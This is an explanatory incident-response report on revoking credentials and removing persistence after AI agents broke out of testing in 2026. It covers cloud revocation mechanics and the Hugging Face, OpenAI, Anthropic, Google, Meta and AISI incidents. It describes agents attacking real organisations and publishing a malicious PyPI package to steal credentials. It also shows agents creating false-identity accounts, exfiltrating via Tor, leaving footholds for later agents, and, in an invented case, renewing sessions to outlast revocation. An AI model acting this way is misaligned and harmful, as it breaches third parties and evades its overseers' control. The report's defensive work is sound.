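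Sonrai notes that a standalone account cannot use this control, and that it doesn't apply to the management account. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* adds that the policies do not restrict the roles that AWS's own services use, or users from outside accounts to whom a resource has granted access directly. They do restrict a member account's root user, the identity that comes with every account and has full access by default. AWS says that administrators cannot change the root user's permissions, so without an organisation a responder has no equivalent way to block a root session.

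According to AWS, changes at this level take time to spread too, but the agent can't remove the denial in the meantime.

Attaching a deny policy in advance saves time during an incident. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* recommends putting a placeholder where the user's identifier would go, so the responder only has to replace it. The team can also test the policy beforehand, which matters because a mistake in it can lock people out of many accounts at once.

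For staff who log in through AWS's central portal, AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* gives the following order, slightly simplified:

1. Add the user to the organisation-level denial.
2. Remove the user's assignments and group memberships, which prevents entry to further roles.
3. Disable the user in the company's separate login system, if it has one.
4. Delete the user's open portal session.
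5. Disable the user in the portal.
6. Keep the denial in place for at least 12 hours.

If the responder disables the user in the portal before deleting the session, they can no longer end that session from the console. The responder then has to re-enable the user, delete the session and disable the user again.

If an administrator only disables someone's company login, that person can keep their cloud access for hours. In an example from AWS, an employee starts a 12-hour session in a role at 8:00, and an administrator revokes the employee's login at 9:00. The role still works until 20:00.

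AWS also supplies a procedure that contains a user or role and saves the original settings so the team can restore them later. By default it runs in a trial mode that only reports what it would change, so it contains nothing until the responder changes that setting. For a role, it denies only older sessions, so it has the same weakness as the button. It also runs inside the account, and Sonrai found it ineffective against the test program.

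### One leaked role and two orders of action

In an invented case, a virtual machine has a role called M, whose credential is valid from 10:00 to 11:00. An agent copies the credential to another computer. It uses M to assume role B, and B to assume role C, and each of those sessions lasts an hour. By 10:30 the team has fixed the vulnerability in the machine. The team then denies access to one role's existing sessions every five minutes, and each denial takes effect after one minute. The agent renews whatever access it can at the last possible moment.

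| Role | Stops working if the team cuts M, B, C | Stops working if the team cuts C, B, M | Stops working if the team cuts only M |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10:31 | 10:41 | 10:31 |
| B | 10:36 | 11:41 | 11:31 |
| C | 10:41 | 12:41 | 12:31 |

A team that first notices damage in C might start there. The agent loses its session in C at 10:31, but it can use B to start another, which the cut-off doesn't affect because the session is newer. It can use M to do the same in B. Just before M stops at 10:41, the agent starts a last session in B, and just before that session expires, it starts a last one in C. This order leaves the agent with access for 2 hours and 11 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for the same three actions in the other order. Against an agent that keeps renewing, cutting C and B first is slightly worse than leaving them alone, because it delays the cut to M by ten minutes.

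With an organisation-level policy, the team could name all three roles at once and set the cut-off a minute or two ahead. If that policy also took one minute to take effect, all the access would end at 10:31. The policy would be the better choice if C could also enter B, because the two roles would then form a loop.

The legitimate program on the machine also loses access at 10:31. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says new credentials become available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, so the program can recover by 10:55 if it requests them. If the team had not closed the security hole in the machine, the agent could collect them too.

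### Google Cloud

Google Cloud service accounts have a similar weakness. A program uses the account's long-lived private key to obtain access tokens, which last 60 minutes by default and up to 12 hours if the organisation has extended the limit. Google Cloud states that these tokens are separate from the key and cannot be revoked. Deleting the key stops the agent from obtaining more tokens with it, but the ones it already has still work.

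An administrator can block those tokens by disabling the service account, deleting it, or applying a deny policy to it. Disabling or deleting the account immediately stops every program that depends on it. A deny policy can be narrower, forbidding sensitive actions while the investigation continues. It also most closely matches AWS's organisation-level denial, because the administrator needs a permission granted by the organisation. An agent whose rights are limited to one project should be unable to lift it. The on-call responder may lack that permission too, so the team should check beforehand who has it.

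Re-enabling the service account too early restores the agent's access. Suppose the agent obtains a one-hour token at 13:55 and the responder disables the account at 14:00. If the team enables it again at 14:20, the token works for another 35 minutes. Google Cloud therefore advises waiting at least 60 minutes before re-enabling the account, or the full token lifetime if the organisation has extended it. The team should also check who holds the Service Account Token Creator role, which lets its holder create tokens for a service account without having its key.

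Like AWS, Google Cloud recommends disabling a key before deleting it. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service account keys* notes that the web console can't disable keys, so the responder needs the command-line tool or a direct request to the service. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change typically takes about two minutes to take effect, while a group membership change can take hours. Removals from a group are generally slower than additions, so a responder should deny the account access directly rather than rely on removing it from a group.

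Users' tokens are easier to deal with because an administrator can revoke them. When someone revokes an access token, Google also invalidates the matching refresh token, which the OAuth standard doesn't require. The command in Google's instructions contains only the token, so a responder who finds a user's token in an agent's files can apparently revoke it without involving the application that received it.

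If nobody knows which users the agent reached, Google suggests a script that revokes its command-line tool's access for everyone in the organisation, and advises teams to prepare and test one in advance. Google's sample requests only one page of the user list, so a large organisation would have to extend it. The sample also does not cover the separate credentials file that developers often create for their own programs, which contains its own refresh token.

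If nobody revokes a refresh token, how long it lasts depends on how often the organisation makes users log in again. Google Cloud sets this interval to 16 hours for new customers, but organisations created before 2023 may never require users to log in again. The setting doesn't affect service accounts. Google also warns that responses may be slow when one team manages the cloud console and another manages user accounts, since an incident may need both teams.

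### Microsoft Entra

To cut off a user in Entra, the responder disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens, but most access tokens already issued keep working until they expire.

Software logs in to Entra as a service principal, using a secret or a certificate. Deleting a secret prevents new logins with it, but an application can have several secrets. Disabling the service principal stops it from obtaining new tokens, whichever secret the agent holds. After either step, tokens already issued generally keep working until they expire.

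Azure Resource Manager apparently doesn't support continuous access evaluation, but it checks the caller's Azure roles on each request. Removing those roles can therefore block a token that is still valid, usually within about ten minutes. The responder has to look for roles at every level, because a user or program may inherit one from a wider group of resources.

Azure gives virtual machines and other services managed identities so that they need no stored secret. Access through these identities can be slower to revoke, because Azure keeps their tokens for around 24 hours and an administrator cannot force an early replacement. If a managed identity gets its access through a group, removing it from the group may not take effect for hours. Removing a role assigned directly to the identity is faster.

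### Kubernetes service account tokens

Software running in a Kubernetes cluster identifies itself with a service account token, which is a signed JWT. The cluster can issue these tokens in several ways, and only some kinds of token can be cancelled individually.

| Kind of token | Usual lifetime | How to invalidate it early |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to a pod, the normal kind for running software | Replaced about every hour, though an old copy may last up to a year | Delete the pod |
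| Requested for a service account without a tie to any object | Set when the program requests it | Delete the service account |
| Older kind, stored in the cluster as a Secret | No expiry | Delete the Secret |

A token tied to a pod contains the pod's unique identifier, and the cluster's central server checks that the pod still exists. Once the pod is gone, the token stops working after a grace period of about a minute. Kubernetes replaces the tokens it places in pods hourly, but by default each one stays valid for up to a year to avoid breaking older software, so a stolen copy can work for as long as the pod keeps running. Clusters also commonly replace a deleted pod automatically, and if the new pod has the same flaw, the agent can steal its token too.

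Responders can't individually revoke a token that isn't tied to any object. They have to delete the service account, which invalidates all its tokens. If they create a new account with the same name, it gets a different identifier, so the old tokens still fail, but it inherits the old account's permissions because the cluster assigns them by name. Legitimate pods that used the old account need a restart to get new tokens. If the 24-hour storage-driver tokens at Hugging Face weren't tied to a pod, responders would have had to delete the driver's service account to invalidate them without waiting for them to expire or replacing the cluster's signing key.

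The responder can also take away the service account's permissions, which the cluster checks on each request. Rules in Kubernetes's standard permission system can only grant access, not explicitly deny it as AWS's can, so the responder must find and remove every rule that grants the account anything, including rules that apply to whole groups of accounts.

Client certificates, which administrators and machines often use to log in to a Kubernetes cluster, are harder to revoke. Kubernetes does not check a list of revoked certificates, so a stolen one works until it expires or the team replaces the certificate authority that signed it. Removing the holder's permissions usually helps, unless the certificate places the holder in the built-in administrators' group, whose members bypass the permission system.

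Deleting a pod or service account may also have no effect on services outside the cluster that check its tokens locally. Cloud providers can exchange a Kubernetes token for temporary cloud credentials, which have their own lifetime. If a compromised pod could assume an AWS role, the responder has to revoke the role's sessions after deleting the pod, because a session the agent started a minute earlier could last for hours.

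## Removing accounts, code and devices the agent left behind

A team can revoke every credential on its list, wait for the last temporary session to expire, and still leave the agent a way back in. Rapid7 describes one in AWS, where customers can store small programs called functions that run on demand. An intruder adds a function that creates a new administrator and returns the password to anyone who opens the function's web address. Opening the address requires no login, so there is no stolen credential to revoke, and the responder has to find and delete the function.

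### Signs and removal

Most of the footholds in this table appeared in the attacks on Hugging Face and OpenAI.

| Foothold | Sign | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Added user or key | The audit log shows a new user, or a new key or password on an old one | Deny the user all actions, delete its credentials, then delete any user the agent created |
| Changed trust policy | A role's list of who may assume it includes an unknown outside account | Restore the list and deny the sessions already open |
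| Application consent | A user's list of authorised applications includes one the user doesn't recognise | Revoke the application's whole authorisation |
| Plugin or cloud function | Code that nobody on the team installed, often with a public address or timer that starts it | Delete the code, its older versions and whatever starts it |
| Privileged container | A pod outside the team's own configuration that can read its host machine's disk | Block new ones, delete the pod and whatever recreates it, and replace the host |
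| VPN device | A device that matches no machine in the company's inventory | Remove the device and revoke the key that enrolled it |
| Changed build workflow | An automated job from an unfamiliar branch, or a workflow file that differs from a trusted copy | Restore the file on every branch and replace any secrets the job could read |
| Altered cache | A stored image or package whose contents differ from the publisher's | Delete the stored copy and fetch a new one from the publisher |
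| Public entrance | A load balancer or public address that appeared during the incident | Delete it |
| Secrets on an outside service | Uploads to file hosts, paste sites or link shorteners | Revoke the secrets, save a copy, then ask the service to delete the original |

A new AWS user can do nothing until someone gives it a credential and permissions, so the log usually shows its creation followed by those two changes. Rapid7 suggests searching for changes to the suspicious user by anyone other than its creator, which can expose a second compromised account. Intruders may also create a separate user for each collaborator, so when many agents are working together, finding one such user is a good reason to look for more.

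The responder also has to check older versions of a function's code. Rapid7 warns that the latest version may look harmless while the function's web address runs an earlier, malicious one. It is safer to start from each address or timer and read the exact version it runs.

Some programs an agent leaves behind can restart after they are deleted. According to noze, at 19:53 on 11 July agents at Hugging Face created a pod with access to its host's disk. They gained full control of the host and set up self-restarting programs across eleven machines. Deleting such programs one by one may achieve nothing if whatever restarts them is still there. The team first has to stop the cluster from accepting new privileged pods. Hugging Face reports that it tightened its admission controls, the checks a cluster makes before it starts a pod.

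Disk copies are easy to overlook. On 19 July a pod that agents had created at OpenAI mounted a copy of a worker machine's disk. Reinstalling the original machine would have left the copy and any secrets on it intact, so responders should also list the disks and snapshots that appeared during the incident.

Revoking a VPN key stops new devices from joining, but devices already on the network may stay connected. noze reports that the stolen Hugging Face key was labeled for build automation. A device that joined with it could have looked like an ordinary build machine, so the responder needs to check the list of devices on the network against a real inventory instead of relying on labels. Tailscale, which makes the VPN, says that flow logs, which record connections between devices, could have reduced the risk. It also recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity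 with a short-lived token from the system it runs on, so there is no stored key for an agent to steal.

An altered cache may do nothing until another program uses it. From 9 July, agents exploited a flaw in OpenAI's Artifactory server to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. If OpenAI's evaluation system had then started or restarted the matching container, it could have run the agents' image. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. Because the two images had the same name, a responder would have needed to compare the stored image's digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents, with the original publisher's. A team that rebuilt machines from the altered cache could have reinstalled the agents' image.

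Responders should search a build system's past activity, including its history of automated runs, as well as its current files. At Hugging Face, agents triggered an automated job that contacted an outside address, and the branch they had used was later deleted. A responder who read only the remaining code would have missed the job.

Outside services are harder to list because the agent can choose almost any service. noze counts more than a hundred single-use addresses at one service that records web requests, along with paste sites and data hidden in the commits and branches of public datasets. Swarm traces also show agents trying to build programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors, so they could sign up for accounts. An account the agent opened itself has no legitimate owner to notice the misuse, so the responder may learn of it only from the agent's transcript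 or network records.

### A rebuilt computer and a token from January

Rebuilding a machine doesn't revoke credentials that someone has already copied from it. In *Miasma worm, Part 2*, Florescu (2026) reports that he reinstalled both of his computers from scratch in mid-May 2026. On 3 June, the Miasma worm, a malicious program that spreads with stolen credentials, used his GitHub access to add its code to his open-source projects. GitHub's logs linked the changes to a token that GitHub CLI, its command-line tool, had obtained on 17 January.

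Reinstalling the computers had given Florescu new local credentials but left the old token valid at GitHub. The worm used the token nearly three weeks after the reinstallation, when it was 137 days old. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because a program that already has a token doesn't need to log in. Florescu thinks the token probably leaked through a compromised software package, but he could not prove it.

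Revoking one of an application's GitHub tokens leaves its other tokens and the user's authorisation of the application in place. Revoking the authorisation invalidates every token the application holds for that user. Logging out of GitHub CLI only removes the token from the computer and doesn't revoke it at GitHub. A developer who doesn't know which computer leaked a token should therefore revoke GitHub CLI's whole authorisation in the account settings and log in again on each computer. This doesn't revoke personal access tokens the developer created by hand, so they need to revoke those separately.

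The worm also disguised the changes it made to two branches in each of five repositories. On the main branches, the changes appeared under the name of GitHub's automation bot. On the others, they appeared under Florescu's name, with routine messages such as "Bump version" and false dates going back to November 2023. A search for the bot's name would have found only half of the ten changes, and a search by date from 3 June would have missed the backdated ones. Florescu found them by checking every branch for the worm's file. He then found the same pair of changes in a repository under a separate organisation account he controlled.

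To remove the code, he moved each affected branch back to the commit before the attack. A new commit undoing the change would have left the worm's 4.3 MB program in the project's history. Other people's linked copies of a repository can still keep the old commit reachable, so he sent GitHub a list of the commits to purge. He also avoided opening the affected projects in an AI code editor, because the worm used AI coding tools to run its program.

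The removal took an afternoon once he could log in. But GitHub's automated systems had suspended his account on 4 June, and support staff did not restore it until 8 June, so the malicious code stayed in his public repositories for those four days.

### Cleaning or rebuilding

A team can clean a machine by removing each foothold, or rebuild it by discarding the machine and creating a new one from an image the team trusts. Cleaning is usually quicker and may let a service keep running, but it works only if the team finds every foothold.

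A rough calculation shows how demanding that is. Suppose an agent left 28 footholds, which is how many administrator accounts and pods OpenAI removed in the first hours of 20 July, and the team has a 95% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the team finds all 28 only 24% of the time:

0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.24

To have a 90% chance of finding every foothold, the team would need a 99.6% chance of finding each one. This assumes that the finds are independent, but in real searches they are less so, because one log query may find every added account or miss them all. Still, a team that has removed many footholds has good reason to suspect there are more.

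A rebuild removes everything on the old machine, including footholds that nobody found. This works only if the agent could not alter the image, configuration or data the team restores. A backup made after the agent got in may bring the foothold back. Agents can also retake a rebuilt machine through the original flaw or, as at OpenAI in July, through a new one.

Rebuilding is also more work. The team has to take services offline, reinstall software, restore data and give every program new credentials. If nobody has practised rebuilding the system from scratch, the team may discover during the incident that an important setting existed only on the old machine.

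Cleaning is defensible when the agent's access was limited and the team can check every possible change against something the agent could not alter. Hugging Face compared its published container images and software packages with their expected digests. According to noze, they matched, so the company did not need to replace them. That check is convincing as long as the digests came from a source the agents could not change.

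Rebuilding is the only defensible option for a machine that an agent has fully controlled. The agent could have replaced the programs responders use to inspect the machine, so a clean result from them proves little. If the agent had administrator rights over a cluster, every machine in it needs rebuilding unless the team can show, from records kept elsewhere, which ones the agent left alone. A long gap in those records is another reason to rebuild, even if the team has found nothing suspicious.

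Some systems, such as the user directory or the code hosting account, are hard to replace during an incident, so the company usually has to clean them instead. The team should review every administrator, application and trust setting in those systems, including the ones that don't look suspicious.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI rebuilt

Hugging Face first disclosed only that it had rebuilt the compromised machines. The scale became clearer on 27 July with the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote it, reported for SANS, a security training organisation, that Hugging Face had rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which reproduces an article from The Register, gives the same figure. Both rely on the post-mortem,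 which had input from Hugging Face, so they don't confirm the figure independently.

Neither account explains whether the third refers to machines, clusters or computing capacity, so it is hard to compare with the known extent of the intrusion. OpenAI counts 41 Hugging Face workers on which its agents ran code but doesn't give the size of the whole system.

Hugging Face probably rebuilt more than the machines it knew were compromised. The agents had scattered code from their benchmark across its systems, and some of it resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. Red Sky Alliance reports that the team struggled to tell the benchmark code from real rootkits and rebuilt a system whenever it was unsure. The agents also left thousands of lines of incoherent text in the activity logs.

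Lee argues that rebuilding from known-good images is better than reconstructing an attack path that the agents may partly have hallucinated. This is persuasive for deciding which machines to replace, because a missed rootkit could undo the whole clean-up, which is worse than losing time to an unnecessary rebuild. But rebuilding doesn't reveal which credentials the agents copied, so Hugging Face still had to decode the logs to find out what to revoke.

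Besides rebuilding the compromised cluster after the second break-in, OpenAI moved research workloads into small virtual machines, initially blocked all their outside network access, and added controls to prevent the creation of public load balancers. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents run code and, according to noze, blocked pods from the cloud metadata service that had given them the machines' credentials. Without such changes, new agents could have tried the same routes into the rebuilt systems.

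### Material that later agents can use

A human intruder who loses access to a system usually remembers how it worked. An agent run may start with no memory of earlier runs, but it can read what they left behind. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the message board passed its accumulated work to a new agent when its computing budget ran low. The new agent had more resources and went on to assign work to others. Stopping the first agent after that handover would have left all the work on the board.

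*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three successive groups of agents at OpenAI, each arising from what the previous one left behind. OpenAI's report broadly supports this, although the groups inherited different things. The second group's model had trained while the first board was open. The agents of 19 July got the stolen signing key from a cache, so they needed no program or account of their own on the server.

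A responder who searches only for running programs and added accounts would miss this kind of foothold. The files in the cache did nothing by themselves, and they became dangerous only when another agent read them. Some places where agents might find such material are easy to overlook:

| Place | What a later run could find there | How to purge it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared caches and package servers | Keys, scripts, and messages in files or directory names | Empty them and refill them from trusted sources |
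| Memory stores, which hold notes that an agent saves in one session and loads in another | Tokens, addresses and instructions for reaching a system | Restore a copy from before the first misuse, or delete everything written since |
| Saved containers and disk snapshots | Open sessions, stolen files and altered tools | Delete them and create new ones from a clean image |
| Instruction files and editor settings in code repositories | Commands that an AI coding tool may carry out | Compare them with a trusted copy on every branch |
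| Logs and transcripts | Secrets that an earlier agent printed | Move them where agents can't read them |
| Training data | Examples of agents using the forbidden route | Exclude the affected runs from future training |

Deleting suspicious files one at a time risks missing some, because agents may have encoded the contents or put a message in a directory name. Emptying the whole cache is safer and usually does little harm, since the server can fetch the legitimate packages again. Emptying a memory store does more harm if people rely on the notes in it. Restoring an older copy keeps some of the useful notes, but the team also has to replace search indexes and backups that contain the deleted notes.

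The restored copy has to predate the first file an agent wrote to the server. OpenAI found that an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April 2026, 67 days before agents took over the server on 26 June. Restoring a copy from 25 June would have removed the administrator accounts but kept the message board. The purge also has to include every shared server. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents exchanged messages on a second Artifactory server on 17 June, so emptying only the server that had failed could have left their notes on the other.

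Before deleting anything, the team should stop new runs and block agents from writing to the shared systems. Otherwise an agent that has already read a key or a set of instructions can post it again after the team deletes it. Once writing is blocked, the team can save a copy of the stored content for the investigation, revoke any secrets in it and delete the original. Agents should get access again only after the team has done this for every system they share.

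What a model learned in training is harder to remove, because deleting files from Artifactory could not have undone the training. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model in the attack and models derived from it. It also moved the affected family of models to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

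## Getting other organisations to revoke what the agent took from them

An AI laboratory can stop its agent and delete its own copies of a stolen credential, but only the issuer or the account's owner can stop the credential from working. If the agent took it from an organisation the laboratory has no relationship with, the laboratory has to identify that organisation, convince it that the warning is real, and wait for it to act. When OpenAI called Hugging Face on 20 July 2026, Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion and begun replacing credentials. A week later, Anthropic had to call companies that had not noticed anything.

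### Four intrusions by Claude

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its Claude models, and on 9 September it disclosed a fourth. All four happened during exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real systems.

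| Model | Victim | What Claude obtained | Date of the run | Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | An unrelated third party | A password in a file, administrator access, then further credentials | January | August |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Application and infrastructure credentials, and users' data | April or later | 23–24 July |
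| Mythos 5 | A security company | Credentials from a malware scanner, which opened a live database | April or later | 23–24 July |
| Internal research model | A company whose server had an address close to the target's | Access tokens, passwords and control of the server | Probably June, which the model took to be the current month | 23–24 July |

Anthropic identified the first three incidents by Friday 24 July and contacted the victims on Monday 27 July. It says the earliest happened in April but doesn't give the day, so between 88 and 117 days passed before it tried to warn that victim. Only the last three days, about 3% of the wait, came after Anthropic had identified the incidents.

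Anthropic found the January run 182 to 242 days after it happened, depending on the exact dates. None of these figures is a full exposure time, because Anthropic has not said when any victim revoked anything. A credential may have expired in the meantime, a victim may have replaced it during routine maintenance, or it may have kept working for days after the call.

Each victim also needed to know what the agent had changed or left on its systems, as well as which passwords to change. In January, Claude changed the system's settings to make the system easier to access. The research model put a remote-control script on the server it had entered, and later stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. Anthropic does not say whether the model removed the script before stopping, so the victim would have to look for it.

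Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and may have taken different credentials each time, so a useful warning would have to cover what it took in all four. In one run it also found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. If so, the company also had to remove those instances' access, and the transcript of a single run might not be enough to trace it.

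### A malicious package that was online for less than an hour

Mythos 5 stole credentials through PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It found a package name in a fictional company's setup instructions for developers, but no such package existed. It published a malicious package under that name and waited for the company to install it.

Fifteen real systems installed the package instead. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors, which run new packages in isolated environments to check for malware. One vendor's scanner had access to working credentials. The package's hidden code sent them to a collection point Claude had set up, and Claude used them to enter the vendor's database.

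PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but this only prevented further installations. The vendor's credentials were already at the collection point and would have kept working until the vendor revoked them. Claude had started collecting credentials within about six actions of finishing the upload, which would have taken between two and seven minutes at the average pace of these runs. Claude was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

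Because Anthropic did not name the vendor, people asked StepSecurity, which also scans Python packages, whether it was the victim (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic Incident*). StepSecurity did not want to assume it was unaffected just because nobody had called, so it asked Anthropic, which confirmed in writing that it was not the victim. Anonymity protects a victim from embarrassment and other attackers, but a laboratory that grants it should expect such questions and have somebody ready to answer them.

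Sharma says that StepSecurity's own scanning environments contain no credentials worth stealing. StepSecurity sells security products, so this is partly advertising, but the principle is sound. If the affected scanner had been set up the same way, the malicious package would still have run, but the vendor would have had nothing to revoke.

### What Google, Meta and the UK's testers have disclosed

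Google's Gemini broke into three organisations' systems in May, also in a test run by Irregular. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Gemini guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google says Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company, and that Google "ensured the three entities were made aware". Google has not said publicly when the organisations learned of the intrusions or whether they changed the credentials.

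Irregular says it notified the laboratories in late July. If nobody warned the three organisations before then, the credentials went unreported for roughly 7 to 13 weeks. The model's decision to stop would not have shortened that time. Deleting the credentials from the public repository would not have either, because anyone could already have copied them.

Google knew about the intrusions in July but disclosed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked (Willison, 2026). Google reasoned that its model had caused no harm and had stopped at once. A private warning to the victims matters more for revocation than a public statement does. But a public statement can lead to other private warnings, as OpenAI's did by prompting Anthropic's search.

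Meta has disclosed less. It confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In a statement that Willison quotes, Meta said the model had "exploited a security vulnerability". NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not give further details of what the model did. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. Meta did not mention credentials in these statements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the victim had any to replace.

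The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected its own incident within four days, compared with months in Anthropic's cases. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents between 25 and 28 July, during tests in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. On the morning of 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI ended every run within an hour.

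Much of the access AISI describes consisted of GitHub accounts the agents had created, some under false identities. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. Because GitHub had issued these accounts, it could deal with them in one place. It worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left and to warn the users they had contacted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reported this work.

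According to Willison's description of a diagram in AISI's technical paper, an outsider who was suspicious of the agent's malicious code tested it in a sandbox, and the agent briefly gained access to that sandbox. This person needed a more specific warning because they would have had to revoke any tokens in the sandbox.

### Channels for a fast warning

A laboratory can send a warning to several kinds of recipient, and they have different powers.

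| Recipient | What it can do | What it may leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Security team of the victim | Revoke credentials and search for footholds | Access to other organisations that the agent gained from there |
| Issuer of the credential | Revoke it even if the owner does not reply | Footholds on the owner's systems |
| Package registry or code host | Remove a package and close the account behind it | Credentials that the package has already stolen |
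| Person who published a secret by mistake | Remove the secret from view, and revoke it if they control it | Everything, if they ignore the message |

The victim's security team is usually the best place to start, but it can be hard to reach. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported on a leak at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that advises other organisations on security. A contractor had left administrator credentials for three of CISA's AWS servers and passwords for dozens of internal systems in a public GitHub repository for almost six months.

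GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, sent nine automated alerts and received no answer. Its researcher emailed the contractor, tried CISA's platform for reporting software flaws, and finally contacted Krebs on 15 May 2026. CISA acknowledged Krebs's message quickly but took more than 48 hours to invalidate the AWS keys. The agency said its many connections with federal and industry partners had slowed the work.

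Those 48 hours were only about 1% of the exposure. CISA has since concluded that reports about an organisation's own systems need a separate channel from reports about its products, and that reporting instructions should appear in several prominent places. Many researchers look for security.txt, a file on an organisation's website that lists its security contacts. GitGuardian's researcher agrees that this file alone is not enough. CISA found from its logs that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own environments, so the delay did no known damage.

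GitGuardian's automated alerts go to the account that exposed the credential. The scanner can find that account without knowing who issued the credential, but the account may belong to a contractor who cannot revoke anything or would prefer that nobody found out. Revocation is quicker if the scanner tells the issuer.

For years, GitHub has recognised many kinds of token by their format and reported any that appear in public repositories to the companies that issued them. Each company then decides what to do. GitHub automatically revokes its own access tokens when they are leaked this way. AWS has been more cautious, restricting what the leaked key can do and leaving the customer to disable it. Automatic revocation may cut off a working service without warning, but an issuer that only notifies the customer depends on them reading the message.

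An issuer can also scan its own site for exposed tokens. OpenAI's agents found 14 user tokens in a dataset on Hugging Face. If those tokens were in plain text, Hugging Face could have found them first by searching for their usual opening characters, and revoked them without outside help.

Scanning is much less useful for what an agent steals from a private system. A password has no distinctive format, and a token in a laboratory's private transcripts never appears in a public repository. In those cases the laboratory has to send the report itself.

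### Proving that the report is genuine

Anyone who has someone else's working token has, in a sense, already proved that it leaked, but it is difficult to show the token to the issuer without making more copies. An email containing it may pass through a shared mailbox, a ticketing system and several support staff.

Some credentials, such as AWS access keys, have a public identifier that a laboratory can report without revealing the secret part. For a token without an identifier, the laboratory can send a fingerprint, which is a string computed from the token by a function that is hard to reverse. The issuer computes fingerprints for its own tokens and looks for a match. If the issuer does not store tokens in a form that allows this, the laboratory can send the token itself, encrypted so that only the issuer's security team can read it.

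Fingerprints are unsafe for weak passwords. A password of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion (26⁸) possible values, so a computer that tests a billion a second would recover it from its fingerprint within three and a half minutes. It is better to report the account name, login time and source address, which the victim can compare with its own logs.

The laboratory should not log in to check whether the credential still works. That would be another unauthorised login, and it would add a misleading entry to the logs the victim is about to search.

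A company that receives a warning also has to check who sent it, because after a well-publicised incident a criminal could easily write in a laboratory's name and ask companies to "confirm" their passwords. The company should contact the laboratory through an address on the laboratory's own website, much as StepSecurity approached Anthropic directly, and should never reply with a secret.

### Warning people before the facts are settled

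Laboratories may want to understand an incident before they call anyone, because early accounts are often wrong. Anthropic later corrected its account of how long the PyPI package had been online and how many systems the research model had entered. It also withdrew its early explanation that Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were simulated.

None of these corrections would have changed the advice to a victim whose credentials appeared in the transcript. A first message needs little more than the name of the account or key, the time the agent obtained it, and the addresses the agent used it from. The laboratory can explain weeks later why the agent did it. If the first message is a false alarm, the victim will have replaced a key unnecessarily. That may cause an outage, but it usually does less harm than leaving a stolen key in use.

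A victim who receives a partial list may also stop too early. The message should therefore make clear that the search is still under way and advise the victim to replace everything the named credentials could open.

### Victims who do not answer

Anthropic was still trying to reach the third victim when it published its report on 30 July. By 9 September it had notified everyone affected. That victim therefore learned of the theft between 3 and 44 days after Anthropic's first attempt to make contact.

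The issuer can sometimes help during such a delay. If the stolen credential opens a cloud account, the cloud provider can probably reach the customer and may be willing to restrict the credential. If the agent used the victim's server to attack others, the hosting company may be able to disconnect it. These companies will be reluctant to act against a paying customer on a stranger's word, so whoever contacts them needs good evidence.

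Responders may not always know whether to contact an account's owner or the service that hosts it. A Modal customer had left open the application that the agents used as a base for attacking Hugging Face, but Modal ran the machines. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the agents had not compromised the company's own platform. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that OpenAI eventually identified four compromised accounts at four different services. If each account had a separate owner, OpenAI had up to eight parties to inform, counting both owners and services.

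In September, researchers reported that AI agents had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, with about 18,000 posts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. If agents post a stolen token on a site that nobody maintains, the laboratory may have nobody to ask to remove the post, but it can still ask the issuer to revoke the token.

### Credentials in the laboratory's transcripts

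The transcripts that reveal a theft also contain what the agent stole. A laboratory that deletes them immediately has fewer copies of the stolen material to protect, but it may no longer be able to tell the victim what to revoke. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, the record of the January run would have been gone before anyone looked for it in August.

Leaving the transcripts as they are is risky too. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide-ranging access to them for an independent investigation, and has publicly released the transcript of the PyPI incident. Each new reader could misuse a credential that still works. Removing secrets before release helps, but a search for plain-text tokens can miss encoded ones, as Hugging Face found with its own logs.

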